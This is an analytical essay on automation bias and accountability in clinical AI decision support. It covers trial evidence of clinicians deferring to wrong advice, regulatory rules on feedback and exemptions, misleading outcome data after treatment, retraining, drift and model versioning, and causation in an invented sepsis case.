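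| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the figures don't measure how well the radiologists would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the results directly to practice because the system was simulated.

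Experience protected readers better in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% of the time with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63.3% of the time with or without the AI.

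*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on whether seeing a model's reasons helps clinicians notice when those reasons are bad. In it, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure accompanied by chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation. Biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

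The explanations were heatmaps that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could therefore see evidence of the fault on the screen, but they mostly failed to use it.

Language models generate fluent explanations that are easier to read than a heatmap, but these don't seem to solve the problem. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a misleading answer often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse. Showing them the model's written reasoning afterwards did not reduce the effect.

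Training is another obvious remedy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out the plan for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, along with conventional resources. One group's recommendations had no errors, and the other's had deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The plan was for these errors to be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

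The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The loss on the three misleading cases was probably larger, since the average includes three cases with sound advice. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI and no untrained group, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none or whether the training helped. It does show that trained participants still scored much lower when some of the advice was wrong.

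A later trial had more encouraging results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light that rated each recommendation by averaging the assessments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, but its members may partly have moved their trust from ChatGPT to the traffic light. If so, a log entry for rejected advice is as ambiguous as one for accepted advice, because the clinician may have deferred to the warning.

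### How much an acceptance tells an investigator

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance on AI as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. If clinicians relied on advice this way, their acceptance would be good evidence that the advice was correct.

The figures in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) make it possible to calculate how good the evidence was in one experiment. The AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. They therefore accepted correct advice in 54.2% of trials and incorrect advice in 15.3%. Among the accepted recommendations, the share that was correct was

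54.2 / (54.2 + 15.3) ≈ 78%.

In the experiment, the advice was correct 75% of the time overall and 78% of the time when a participant accepted it, so acceptance added almost no evidence that the advice was correct. With the richest display of the advice, participants followed correct advice more often than with the simplest (77.4% against 67.8%), but they caught errors less often (35.4% against 43.8%). A hospital that switched from the simplest display to the richest would see more acceptances in its log and might take them as a sign of better decisions.

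These numbers will vary with the task and the people, but a hospital can do the same calculation for its own software if it later finds out which recommendations were correct.

### Recording the clinician's view first

A hospital can make acceptance more informative by asking clinicians to record their own view before the software displays its advice. If the doctor in the pneumonia example had entered "viral infection" beforehand, the record would be evidence that the doctor agreed independently. If the doctor had entered "pneumonia", the record would show that the diagnosis changed after the advice appeared, but not whether the doctor had checked anything in between.

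Such a record may also protect clinicians. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. This fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes longer but reduces legal risk.

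In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues measured some of the drawbacks of having physicians answer before they see an AI's analysis. They gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own analysis with the physician's. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other had to answer before seeing it. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered first, and 85% when the AI went first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the AI-first group also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which probably wasn't. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half when the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

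The physicians in one group had recorded a first answer, so the researchers could see how the advice changed it. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%, figures that an ordinary log of accepted advice would not contain.

The trial also found that the AI's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, was sometimes influenced by the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician answered first, but in only 3% of those where the AI answered first. When the physician answered first, the model received that answer with an instruction to disregard it. An investigator could easily mistake the resulting agreement for two separate opinions. Developers can prevent this by having the software generate and save its advice before it receives the clinician's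 view.

Even when the two opinions are separate, agreement can be misleading. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", where an AI agrees with a clinician's mistaken first assessment and the clinician stops looking for another diagnosis. They estimated that this happens in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. The record would then show independent agreement, although the advice did harm by ending the search.

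A clinician in a hurry can get around the design by typing any plausible diagnosis to unlock the advice, or by asking a chatbot on a phone first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to answer first did not always follow the procedure. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answer. The physicians were volunteers in a supervised one-hour session, so compliance would probably be worse on a busy ward.

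The design also suits some software much better than others. A doctor who asks for a second opinion usually already has an opinion to record, but an alert is meant to raise a problem the clinician hadn't considered. The sepsis nurse could not have recorded a view about sepsis before 05:00 unless something had given her or him a reason to consider it.

### Timing the click and asking for reasons

Software can easily record how long advice was on the screen. A clinician who accepts a long recommendation after one second can't have read it and compared it with the chart in that time. A longer time proves little about whether the clinician checked the advice, since they may have been answering the phone or attending to another patient. The sepsis nurse closed the alert within about a minute, which is too short for much of an examination, but this doesn't show whether the nurse examined the patient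 at 04:45.

Even precise measurements of attention may not reveal that a clinician deferred to the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study that tracked the eye movements of ten readers. Where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same kind of case without AI. They also looked slightly less closely at these cases, with their eyes settling on 0.44 spots per second instead of 0.47 and staying on each for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Total reading time rose with the number of marks the AI had placed on the image, from 25 seconds with none to 34 with four or more. A hospital that rewarded long viewing times would therefore partly be rewarding staff for reading images with more AI marks, and staff could inflate their times by leaving images open.

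A written reason can help show whether a doctor was persuaded by the advice or simply deferred to it. A doctor who writes "no crackles in the chest, normal white cell count" has named findings that an investigator can check, whereas "agree with AI" suggests that the doctor checked nothing. Doctors might also be more careful if they know that someone may read their reasons. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch said that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their decisions.

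But writing reasons takes time, and the poor quality of many override reasons suggests that acceptance reasons would probably be poor too if hospitals demanded one every time. Clinicians could also paste in the software's explanation or have a language model write a reason. Hospitals would do better to ask only for high-risk decisions, and to ask for something the software didn't have, such as a finding from the physical examination. A clinician could invent that too, but doing so would falsify a medical record, which is much more serious than clicking "agree".

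All of these designs push clinicians to rely more on their own judgement, which is not always an improvement. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, about two thirds of the overrides rejected correct advice. A hospital may have to choose between the most informative record and the best treatment for its patients. Where the software is clearly more accurate than the staff, the hospital should choose the best treatment.

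### Tracking and tracing

A clinician's final click is often taken as proof that a human was in control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter test, which they called meaningful human control and developed with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the whole system, including the people in it, responds to the morally relevant reasons in the situation. If those reasons were different, it would behave differently.
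- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracing in this sense requires more than traceability. A log can link an action to a person who understood nothing about the system.

In the sepsis case, the most important reason at 05:00 was the patient's condition. If the nurse examined the patient and would have called a doctor on finding signs of sepsis, the decision tracked that reason, even if the examination missed something. If the nurse closed the alert without looking, the decision did not track it, because the nurse would have clicked the same way whether the patient was healthy or dying. The record is consistent with either account. At 02:00 the nurse had no opportunity to respond to the score of 57, because it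 was visible only inside a chart that nobody had opened.

The nurse meets part of the tracing condition, since nurses know that they answer for the care of their patients. But the nurse would also have to understand the system, including that about one alert in four was right and that the software gave no alerts below 60. If the hospital never explained this, the nurse does not meet the rest of the condition. A manager could meet the condition instead, because only one person has to. But if the managers raised the threshold without estimating how many patients this would affect, they didn't understand the likely effects either. The developer knew the model but perhaps not the hospital's threshold. The hospital could therefore have a complete log with a name beside every step and still fail the tracing condition.

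Omeljančiuk and colleagues list five requirements for meaningful human control in medicine, and traceability is only part of one. The others include the primacy of clinical judgement and a ban on forced automation. These requirements focus on the clinician, who can't meet them alone. In *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) point out that clinicians cannot exercise meaningful oversight if their organisation gives them neither the information nor the time to inspect the software's output.

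### The FDA's reliance on independent review

Independent review by a clinician is one of the four conditions for exempting software from American device regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how developers can meet this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January and slightly corrected on 29 January. The guidance recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the data it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output point out relevant gaps, such as missing data for the patient.

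According to the guidance, automation bias can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. The exemption does not cover urgent decisions, so the invented hospital's sepsis score would count as a regulated device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision is "time critical".

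The program that suggested a viral infection might well avoid regulation. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that proposes diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a clinician to review, even if it proposes only one because the alternatives are highly improbable. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, allowing single recommendations is a significant change from the 2022 version of the guidance. It also makes it easier for clinicians to defer to the software, since they can accept a single diagnosis with one click but would have to choose from a list.

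The experiments give the agency's assumption only weak support. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had more than 12 minutes per case, other sources to consult and training in how to evaluate AI, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores considerably, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify, which would affect complicated recommendations even when clinicians aren't rushed. Cooley criticises the agency for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004. The newer evidence suggests that the concern was justified and also applies to software the agency exempts.

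The agency has a good reply. Congress wrote the exemption, and the legal test is whether the software is intended to enable independent review, not whether every clinician carries it out. Many of the worst results come from studies of mammograms, brain scans and chest X-rays, and the agency already regulates software that analyzes medical images. The physicians misled by ChatGPT did not receive the information about testing and limitations that the guidance recommends, and scores improved in a later trial that supplied a measure of accuracy and a warning for each case. Regulation would not end deference either, since clinicians can defer to an approved device just as easily. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did better with AI than without it, so a rule that kept such software off the market could harm patients more than it helped them.

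This is a reasonable defence of using the exemption to decide which software the agency should examine before sale, but an exemption is not evidence that a particular doctor reviewed a particular recommendation. The guidance already says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for the advice. If those tests included some deliberately wrong recommendations, they would show how often users catch errors, and hospitals could consult that figure before treating "accepted" as a sign that someone had checked the advice.

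## Feedback loops from use back to design

If a hospital finds that its clinicians rarely catch the software's bad advice, it has to change the software or how it uses the software. A feedback loop is the path by which logs, overrides, challenges and patient outcomes lead to such changes. The loop also affects who deserves blame, because people who received reports of a fault can't easily claim they had no way of knowing about it.

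### Six steps and their owners

| Step | What happens | Who should own it | Where it often breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The system saves scores, overrides and comments, and staff file incident reports | The hospital, using functions the developer built | Incident reports and outcomes sit in other systems, with no link to the alert |
| Review | Someone reads the reports and checks any pattern against patient data | A named clinician or safety committee | Nobody has the job, or the time to do it |
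| Decision | Someone with authority orders a change, accepts the risk or stops the software | The hospital for settings, the developer for the model | Each waits for the other |
| Change | Engineers alter a threshold, a screen or the model | Whoever controls that part | The hospital may not alter the model, and the developer has other priorities |
| Re-test | Someone runs the old and new versions on the same past patients | The developer, with a local check by the hospital | The test covers only the reported fault |
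| Notice | Clinicians learn what changed, and those who complained get a reply | The hospital, with information from the developer | Staff keep working around a fault that no longer exists |

Penda Health, the clinic network in Nairobi, completed most of these steps during its first study of AI Consult. It noticed that some warnings produced too many pop-ups and relaxed the rule behind them. Penda had built the software itself, so it didn't have to persuade another company to act.

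The feedback loop is longer when a hospital buys its software. Epic released a better version of its sepsis model in 2022, yet more than 100 organisations were still using the first version three years later. Some of them may have checked that the old version worked well enough for their patients, but a developer's correction can't protect a hospital's patients until the hospital installs it.

The re-test should cover much more than the reported fault. Chen and colleagues found that software often made a new, unrelated unsafe proposal soon after being corrected, which a test of only the original error would miss.

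### What American software has to export

The United States has written part of the capture step into its certification rules for health record software. Under criterion 170.315(b)(11), the software must let clinicians give electronic feedback on certain alerts, and must let a limited group of users export that feedback in a form that a computer can process. *Decision support interventions* (2024), the government's guide to the criterion, lists six fields that every export must contain at a minimum. For a warning about a penicillin allergy, they might look like this:

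| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Penicillin allergy warning |
| Action taken | Overrode |
| User feedback, if any | "Took amoxicillin last year without a reaction" |
| User | The prescribing doctor's account |
| Date | 3 March |
| Location | Ward 6 |

The list doesn't include the patient, the version of the software or the outcome. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, wanted hospitals to be able to combine the exported feedback with other data. But to find out whether the patient on Ward 6 had an allergic reaction, a hospital needs at least one field beyond the minimum. Without the version, it also can't tell whether a complaint is about the current software or a fault the developer has already fixed.

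ONC first proposed a requirement of this kind in 2015. Many commenters replied that existing systems already let clinicians document their decisions about alerts, and ONC did not adopt it. According to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), the rule that created the present criterion, later research found that such functions were not widely available. Commenters on the new proposal objected that recording the action taken would push designers towards simple yes/no alerts. ONC kept the field for the action taken but let developers and their customers decide which actions to record, such as viewing, declining or modifying a recommendation. Hospitals may leave the function off, and clinicians do not have to comment.

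The biggest gap is that the requirement covers only what ONC calls evidence-based interventions, roughly alerts that follow written rules. A risk score calculated from a fixed clinical guideline would normally count as one. A model that learned patterns from past patients is "predictive", so the requirement doesn't apply to it. If the sepsis score in the invented case is such a model, comments about it don't have to be exportable.

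Predictive scores need feedback at least as much as evidence-based alerts do, because a learned model's faults mostly appear in use, whereas an expert can find many of a rule's faults by reading it. ONC, however, agreed with commenters who thought feedback was most appropriate for evidence-based alerts. That view has some merit, since a doctor can often say exactly why a rule is wrong but may be able to say only that a score looks too low.

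ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule published on 28 October, keeps the feedback requirement for evidence-based interventions but moves it to a new paragraph, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). When the rule takes effect on 28 December, certified software will no longer have to come with a description of how its developer monitors and updates a predictive model. Hospitals that want this information will probably have to negotiate for it. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their software contracts because many of the removed capabilities will now depend on them.

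### Forty unread comments

Before the hospital in the sepsis case simplified its alert screen, clinicians could type a comment when they closed a sepsis alert. In forty of these comments, clinicians wrote that the score reads low in patients on beta-blockers. The system had saved the comments, but nobody had read them. Beta-blockers slow the heart, and a fast pulse is a sign of sepsis, so a score that relies on pulse may underrate the risk for people who take them, including the patient who scored 57 at 02:00.

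Each clinician knew about a few patients, but no one knew the pattern. That ignorance excuses the hospital only if it was not negligent. Before the comments came in, the hospital could hardly have foreseen this particular error, although the developer might have found it by testing the model on patients who took common heart drugs. Afterwards, anyone who read the comments could have discovered it, and the hospital had invited its staff to write them. A doctor who types a warning into a box on a safety alert may reasonably think she has reported the fault and need not do so again.

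If someone had the job of reading the comments and neglected it, that person deserves much of the blame. If nobody had the job, the blame falls on the managers who switched on the comment box without assigning a reader. Their ignorance of the beta-blocker problem would not excuse them, since accepting that excuse would reward hospitals for leaving complaints unread. A hospital could protect itself even more easily by removing the comment box, so the design record should state who approved its removal and why.

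Hindsight can make the comments look clearer than they were. If clinicians typed 400 comments in a year, someone reading them all would have noticed within a day or so that forty were about the same drugs, but if they typed 40,000, someone reading a random sample of 500 would probably have found none or one of the forty. All forty might also have come from one doctor with a theory. A fair investigator asks what a sensible review would have found at the time, which may be much less than a search for "beta-blocker" finds after a death.

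The comments don't prove that the clinicians were right, either. At the threshold of 60, the software alerts staff to 30 of the hospital's 50 patients with sepsis. Suppose that ten of the 50 take beta-blockers, and that the software catches four of those ten (40%) and 26 of the other 40 (65%). With only ten patients on beta-blockers, the difference could easily be chance. A developer with 100 similar customers could check about 1,000 such patients, which would be enough to tell whether the difference is real.

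The hospital's main duty was therefore to pass the comments on to the developer, who would then have known about the suspected fault and shared the responsibility for testing it. Because the hospital did not do this, the developer has a better excuse than the hospital, unless the developer gave its customers no practical way to report problems.

The hospital could also have warned its staff while it waited for an answer. A short notice that the score may be too low in patients on beta-blockers would have taken little effort. It would not have helped at 02:00, when nobody had the chart open, but at 05:00 the nurse would have known from it that a score of 64 probably understated the danger. The nurse dismissed the alert without information that colleagues had already supplied, so part of the responsibility for the dismissal belongs to whoever should have passed that information on.

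### Whether feedback changes what clinicians do

Hospitals can also give clinicians feedback on how they respond to alerts. *Effects of a computerized feedback intervention on safety performance by junior doctors* (Redwood, Ngwenya and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this on 88 junior doctors at a large teaching hospital in Britain's National Health Service. For four months, half of them received a weekly email with a link to a personal dashboard showing how often they had triggered serious prescribing warnings and how often they had ignored messages about abnormal laboratory results.

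The researchers compared the groups on four measures, separately for first-year doctors and for more senior ones. Only one of the eight comparisons showed a clear effect:

| First-year doctors | Laboratory alerts ignored before | Laboratory alerts ignored during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| With the dashboard | 53.6% | 29.2% |
| Without it | 47.9% | 47.0% |

Among the more senior doctors, the share of ignored laboratory alerts fell from 38% to 31%. But it fell about equally with and without the dashboard, so the dashboard probably didn't cause the change. A hospital that had given everyone a dashboard, with no comparison group, would have seen the same fall and might well have credited the dashboard.

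Even the improvement among first-year doctors is hard to interpret. The system classed an alert as accepted or ignored according to which button the doctor clicked, whatever happened to the patient. Doctors who know that someone is counting their clicks can improve their figures by clicking "accept". Redwood and colleagues thought this less likely because the hospital could trace every click to an individual, and accepting an alert without thinking is a serious breach of professional standards. But traceability also gives doctors a reason to make their record look good. The researchers describe their own evidence as weak.

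In interviews, doctors said the dashboard misrepresented them. They often entered orders that senior doctors had given, so the warnings recorded against their accounts concerned other people's decisions. The hospital's database correctly recorded which account had placed each order, but a manager who used it to assign responsibility would often have blamed the wrong doctor.

The trial took place in 2011, and its prescribing warnings were about allergies, doses and drug interactions, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to AI scores. Penda's experience is more recent and more encouraging. Its clinicians resolved more of the red alerts after seeing how they compared with colleagues, but Penda made several other changes in the same period, so nobody can tell how much the comparisons contributed.

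### When treatment makes a correct model look wrong

Outcome data can mislead even if every entry is accurate, although they seem more objective than comments or clicks. Suppose the sepsis software flags 100 patients and correctly predicts that 60 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations. The log then contains 30 deteriorations among 100 flagged patients. An analyst who compares this with the predicted 60 will conclude that the software predicts twice the true risk, when in fact 30 patients avoided harm because staff acted on the prediction. Such a prediction is called self-defeating because people's response to it stops it from coming true.

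Treatment can also distort how well the model appears to rank patients. Add a second group of 100 patients at medium risk, who don't set off an alert and whom staff don't treat:

| | Deteriorations without the software | Deteriorations with the software |
|---|---|---|
| 100 high-risk patients | 60 | 30 |
| 100 medium-risk patients | 40 | 40 |
| All 200 patients | 100 | 70 |
| Area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.45 |

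Deteriorations fell by 30%, but by this measure the model became worse than random guessing, because the patients it classified as high-risk now did better than the others.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The hospital builds an accurate model of six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to the patients predicted to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

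Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone is treated, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Under the new policy, 70 and 20 survive. Twenty more patients have died within six months, but the area under the curve has risen from 0.65 to 0.75 because survival now differs more between the two groups. A committee that monitors only the area under the curve would see an improvement and might not notice the additional deaths.

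Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases exist even in a very simple setting, with one yes/no patient characteristic and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. They work through eight combinations of past policy, new policy and change in the area under the curve. The area rises in four combinations and falls in four, and the model is harmful in two of each. To tell whether a model is harmful, the hospital therefore needs to know not only the direction of the change but also whom it treated before, whom it treats now, and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. In simulations with realistic treatment effects, the area sometimes rose by more than 0.1 for harmful models.

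They also prove a result about calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks. If a model is well calibrated on the historical data and remains so once clinicians base treatment on it, it is useless for those decisions. A model that predicts a 60% risk of deterioration for a group is well calibrated before use if 60% of the group deteriorate. If 60% still deteriorate after staff start responding to the alerts, calibration is stable, which committees usually welcome, but the response made no difference to that outcome.

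These proofs don't apply exactly to a real ward, where some patients received treatment before the software arrived and the mix of patients changes. But they do refute the general assumption that accuracy after launch measures benefit.

Alerts can also change which patients are recorded as having sepsis. Suppose the hospital counts patients as septic if staff took blood cultures and gave antibiotics. At the threshold of 60, 30 of 125 alerts are for patients with sepsis, or 24%. If cautious staff take cultures and start antibiotics after 20 of the 95 false alerts, the log will contain 50 apparently correct alerts, or 40%. The software will seem more accurate because staff gave 20 patients antibiotics they didn't need. The hospital can avoid this by asking reviewers to diagnose a sample of patients from their charts without knowing who set off an alert.

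### Retraining on the log

Developers often retrain a model on recent data when its accuracy falls, but this can harm patients if the accuracy statistic is misleading. For the 100 flagged patients, the retrained model estimates a 30% risk. If the software sends an alert only when the risk is above 50%, staff no longer get alerts for these patients. They don't treat them early, and 60 deteriorate instead of 30. If the developer then retrains the model on those results, its estimate returns to 60% and the alerts resume. The software could alternate between good and bad versions indefinitely, because each good version prevents the deterioration that the next model would need in its training data to flag these patients. Mixing equal amounts of old and new data gives an estimate of 45%, which is still too low for an alert.

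Retraining could also distort the beta-blocker correction. Patients on beta-blockers often got no alert and deteriorated, while other patients got one and recovered. A model retrained on this log may treat beta-blockers themselves as making sepsis more dangerous. It would then raise these patients' scores, as the clinicians wanted, but by an amount that depends on how well the hospital treated everyone else.

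If the developer knows how many patients received treatment and how well the treatment works, it can correct the figures. Let *r* be the risk without treatment, *t* the share of flagged patients whom staff treat, and *e* the share of deteriorations that treatment prevents. The observed rate is then

*o* = *r*(1 − *te*), so *r* = *o* / (1 − *te*).

With *o* = 0.30, *t* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the formula gives the correct risk without treatment, 0.60. But if the developer wrongly believes that treatment prevents only 30% of deteriorations, the formula gives 0.43, and the alerts stop. The formula also assumes that staff don't choose whom to treat according to how ill patients look, but they do. More elaborate models that include treatment as an input can adjust for recorded measurements, but not for what a nurse saw at the bedside and didn't record.

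A more reliable method is to withhold some alerts at random and see what happens to those patients. But if the hospital withheld ten of the 100 alerts, about six of those ten patients would deteriorate instead of three, which is very hard to justify once people have good reason to think the alerts work. Hospitals have gentler options, such as running the software in shadow mode before launch, introducing it ward by ward in random order, or comparing patients just above and just below the threshold, as Gallo and colleagues did. Developers can also retrain only on data from before the software was in use, but those data go out of date.

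All of these methods help estimate what would have happened without the software. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that this is what matters, since a model benefits patients only by changing how clinicians treat them. In the table above, the most important comparison is between 100 deteriorations and 70. A hospital that knows those two totals can judge the software without looking at its accuracy.

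### Drift and how to notice it

Some falls in accuracy do mean something has gone wrong. One cause is drift, a change in the patients, the data or the care that makes a model perform differently from when its developer tested it. For example, a laboratory might replace an analyser and start sending results in different units, or a new treatment might weaken the link between a measurement and the outcome.

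A hospital can detect some kinds of drift within a day, without waiting for outcomes, by tracking the number of alerts, the average score and the share of missing measurements. When Covid-19 arrived, anyone who compared the first Epic model's rising alerts with the falling number of patients could have seen that conditions had changed. Checking whether a model's predictions are still right takes longer, and by then treatment has influenced the outcomes.

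Monitoring therefore needs a person who can tell drift from successful treatment. If the scores and the mix of patients are stable but fewer of the flagged patients deteriorate, effective treatment is a likely explanation. If the scores changed abruptly on the day the laboratory switched analysers, the new data are probably the cause. An automatic rule can't reliably make this judgement. For example, a hospital that switched off any model whose area under the curve fell below 0.5 would switch off the software that prevented 30 deteriorations. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise calls to monitor and update medical AI because those calls put predictive accuracy first.

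There is little public evidence about how well hospitals monitor their models. In the proposal for the October 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2025), the agency proposed dropping its transparency requirements partly because it knew of no public evidence that they had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. But hospitals had only had the required information since the start of 2025, and they seldom announce that they have stopped using a faulty product, so the lack of published examples proves little about what they do.

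### Changing a model and keeping the old one

A developer may need a new FDA review to correct a significant fault in a regulated device, such as the sepsis score, which gives it a reason to delay the correction. FDA guidance dated August 2025 describes how developers can get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan together with the device, the developer can make the listed changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan.

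For the sepsis score, a plan might allow the developer to retrain the model with information about heart drugs. It could require the new version to catch at least as many cases of sepsis as the old one, both overall and among patients on beta-blockers, and to increase false alerts by no more than 5%. The developer would have to commit to these tests before knowing the results. If the new version failed one of them and the developer released it anyway, an investigator could clearly see that the developer had departed from the plan.

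However, a plan does not prevent bad updates if its tests are poorly chosen. If the developer agreed to judge new versions by their accuracy on current hospital data, it could follow every step and still release a model that had learned not to flag patients like those whom treatment had saved. The plan also binds only the developer, so it would not cover a hospital's decision to change a threshold that the software lets it adjust.

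Every update makes past decisions harder to examine because the version used at the time goes out of service. Developers and hospitals should not delay a correction for this reason. They can remove version 4.1, which produced the score of 57, from the wards and keep a copy for investigators, along with the code that prepared its data, the hospital's settings, and some test patients with known scores. If the stored copy gives those patients the same scores as before, an investigator can rely on it.

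This archive can become large. If 100 hospitals each adjust a developer's model to their own patients every three months, they will create 400 versions a year. The contract should state who keeps each version and for how long. A model that learns continuously has no fixed versions unless the developer saves a copy at set intervals, so a hospital that can't link each score to a saved copy should not allow continuous learning.

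A corrected version can become evidence. Suppose that version 4.2 takes beta-blockers into account and gives the patient a score of 63 at 02:00. This shows that the developer can now build a model that would have sent an alert, but the family's lawyer would present it as proof that the original software should have sent one. Whether the developer should have built such a model before that night depends largely on what its customers had told it by then, and this hospital had forty comments that it never passed on.

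## From a record of events to a cause of harm

The argument's second premise is that an investigator can tell from a good record whose decision caused the harm. Suppose the record of the sepsis night is complete and shows why the managers chose 60, whether the nurse examined the patient, and who should have read the forty comments. The investigator still has to work out what would have happened if one of these people had acted differently, because the record covers only what they did.

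Lawyers approach this with the but-for test, in which they ask whether the patient would have died anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and in tort law, which covers compensation for harm.

A person can be at fault without having caused the harm. In *Doull v. Foster*, decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in 2021, Laura Doull had seen a nurse practitioner three times in the spring of 2011 about shortness of breath. The nurse practitioner attributed it to asthma and allergies, but Doull had blood clots in her lungs, and she died of the complications in 2015. A jury found that the nurse practitioner had negligently missed the clots and that a doctor had negligently supervised her, but that neither failure caused the death. A defence expert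 had testified that the clots were already chronic, so an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing. The court upheld the verdict. Even a perfect record of the visits would not have settled the experts' disagreement about what an earlier diagnosis would have achieved.

### Four candidates in the sepsis case

To apply the test, an investigator changes one fact and works out what would have followed. Suppose for now that antibiotics given before 07:00 would have saved the patient, and that staff need 90 minutes to give the first dose after an alert they take seriously.

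| Candidate | The change | What else must be true for the patient to live |
|---|---|---|
| The raised threshold | The threshold is still 50 | The nurse responds to an alert at 02:00 and a doctor orders antibiotics |
| The closed alert | The nurse examines the patient at 05:00 | The nurse finds signs of sepsis and gets a doctor to order antibiotics |
| The unread comments | Someone reads them and tells the developer | The hospital has version 4.2 by that night, its score of 63 sets off an alert at 02:00, and staff respond |
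| The doctor who was not called | The nurse phones the on-call doctor at 05:00 | The doctor comes and orders antibiotics |

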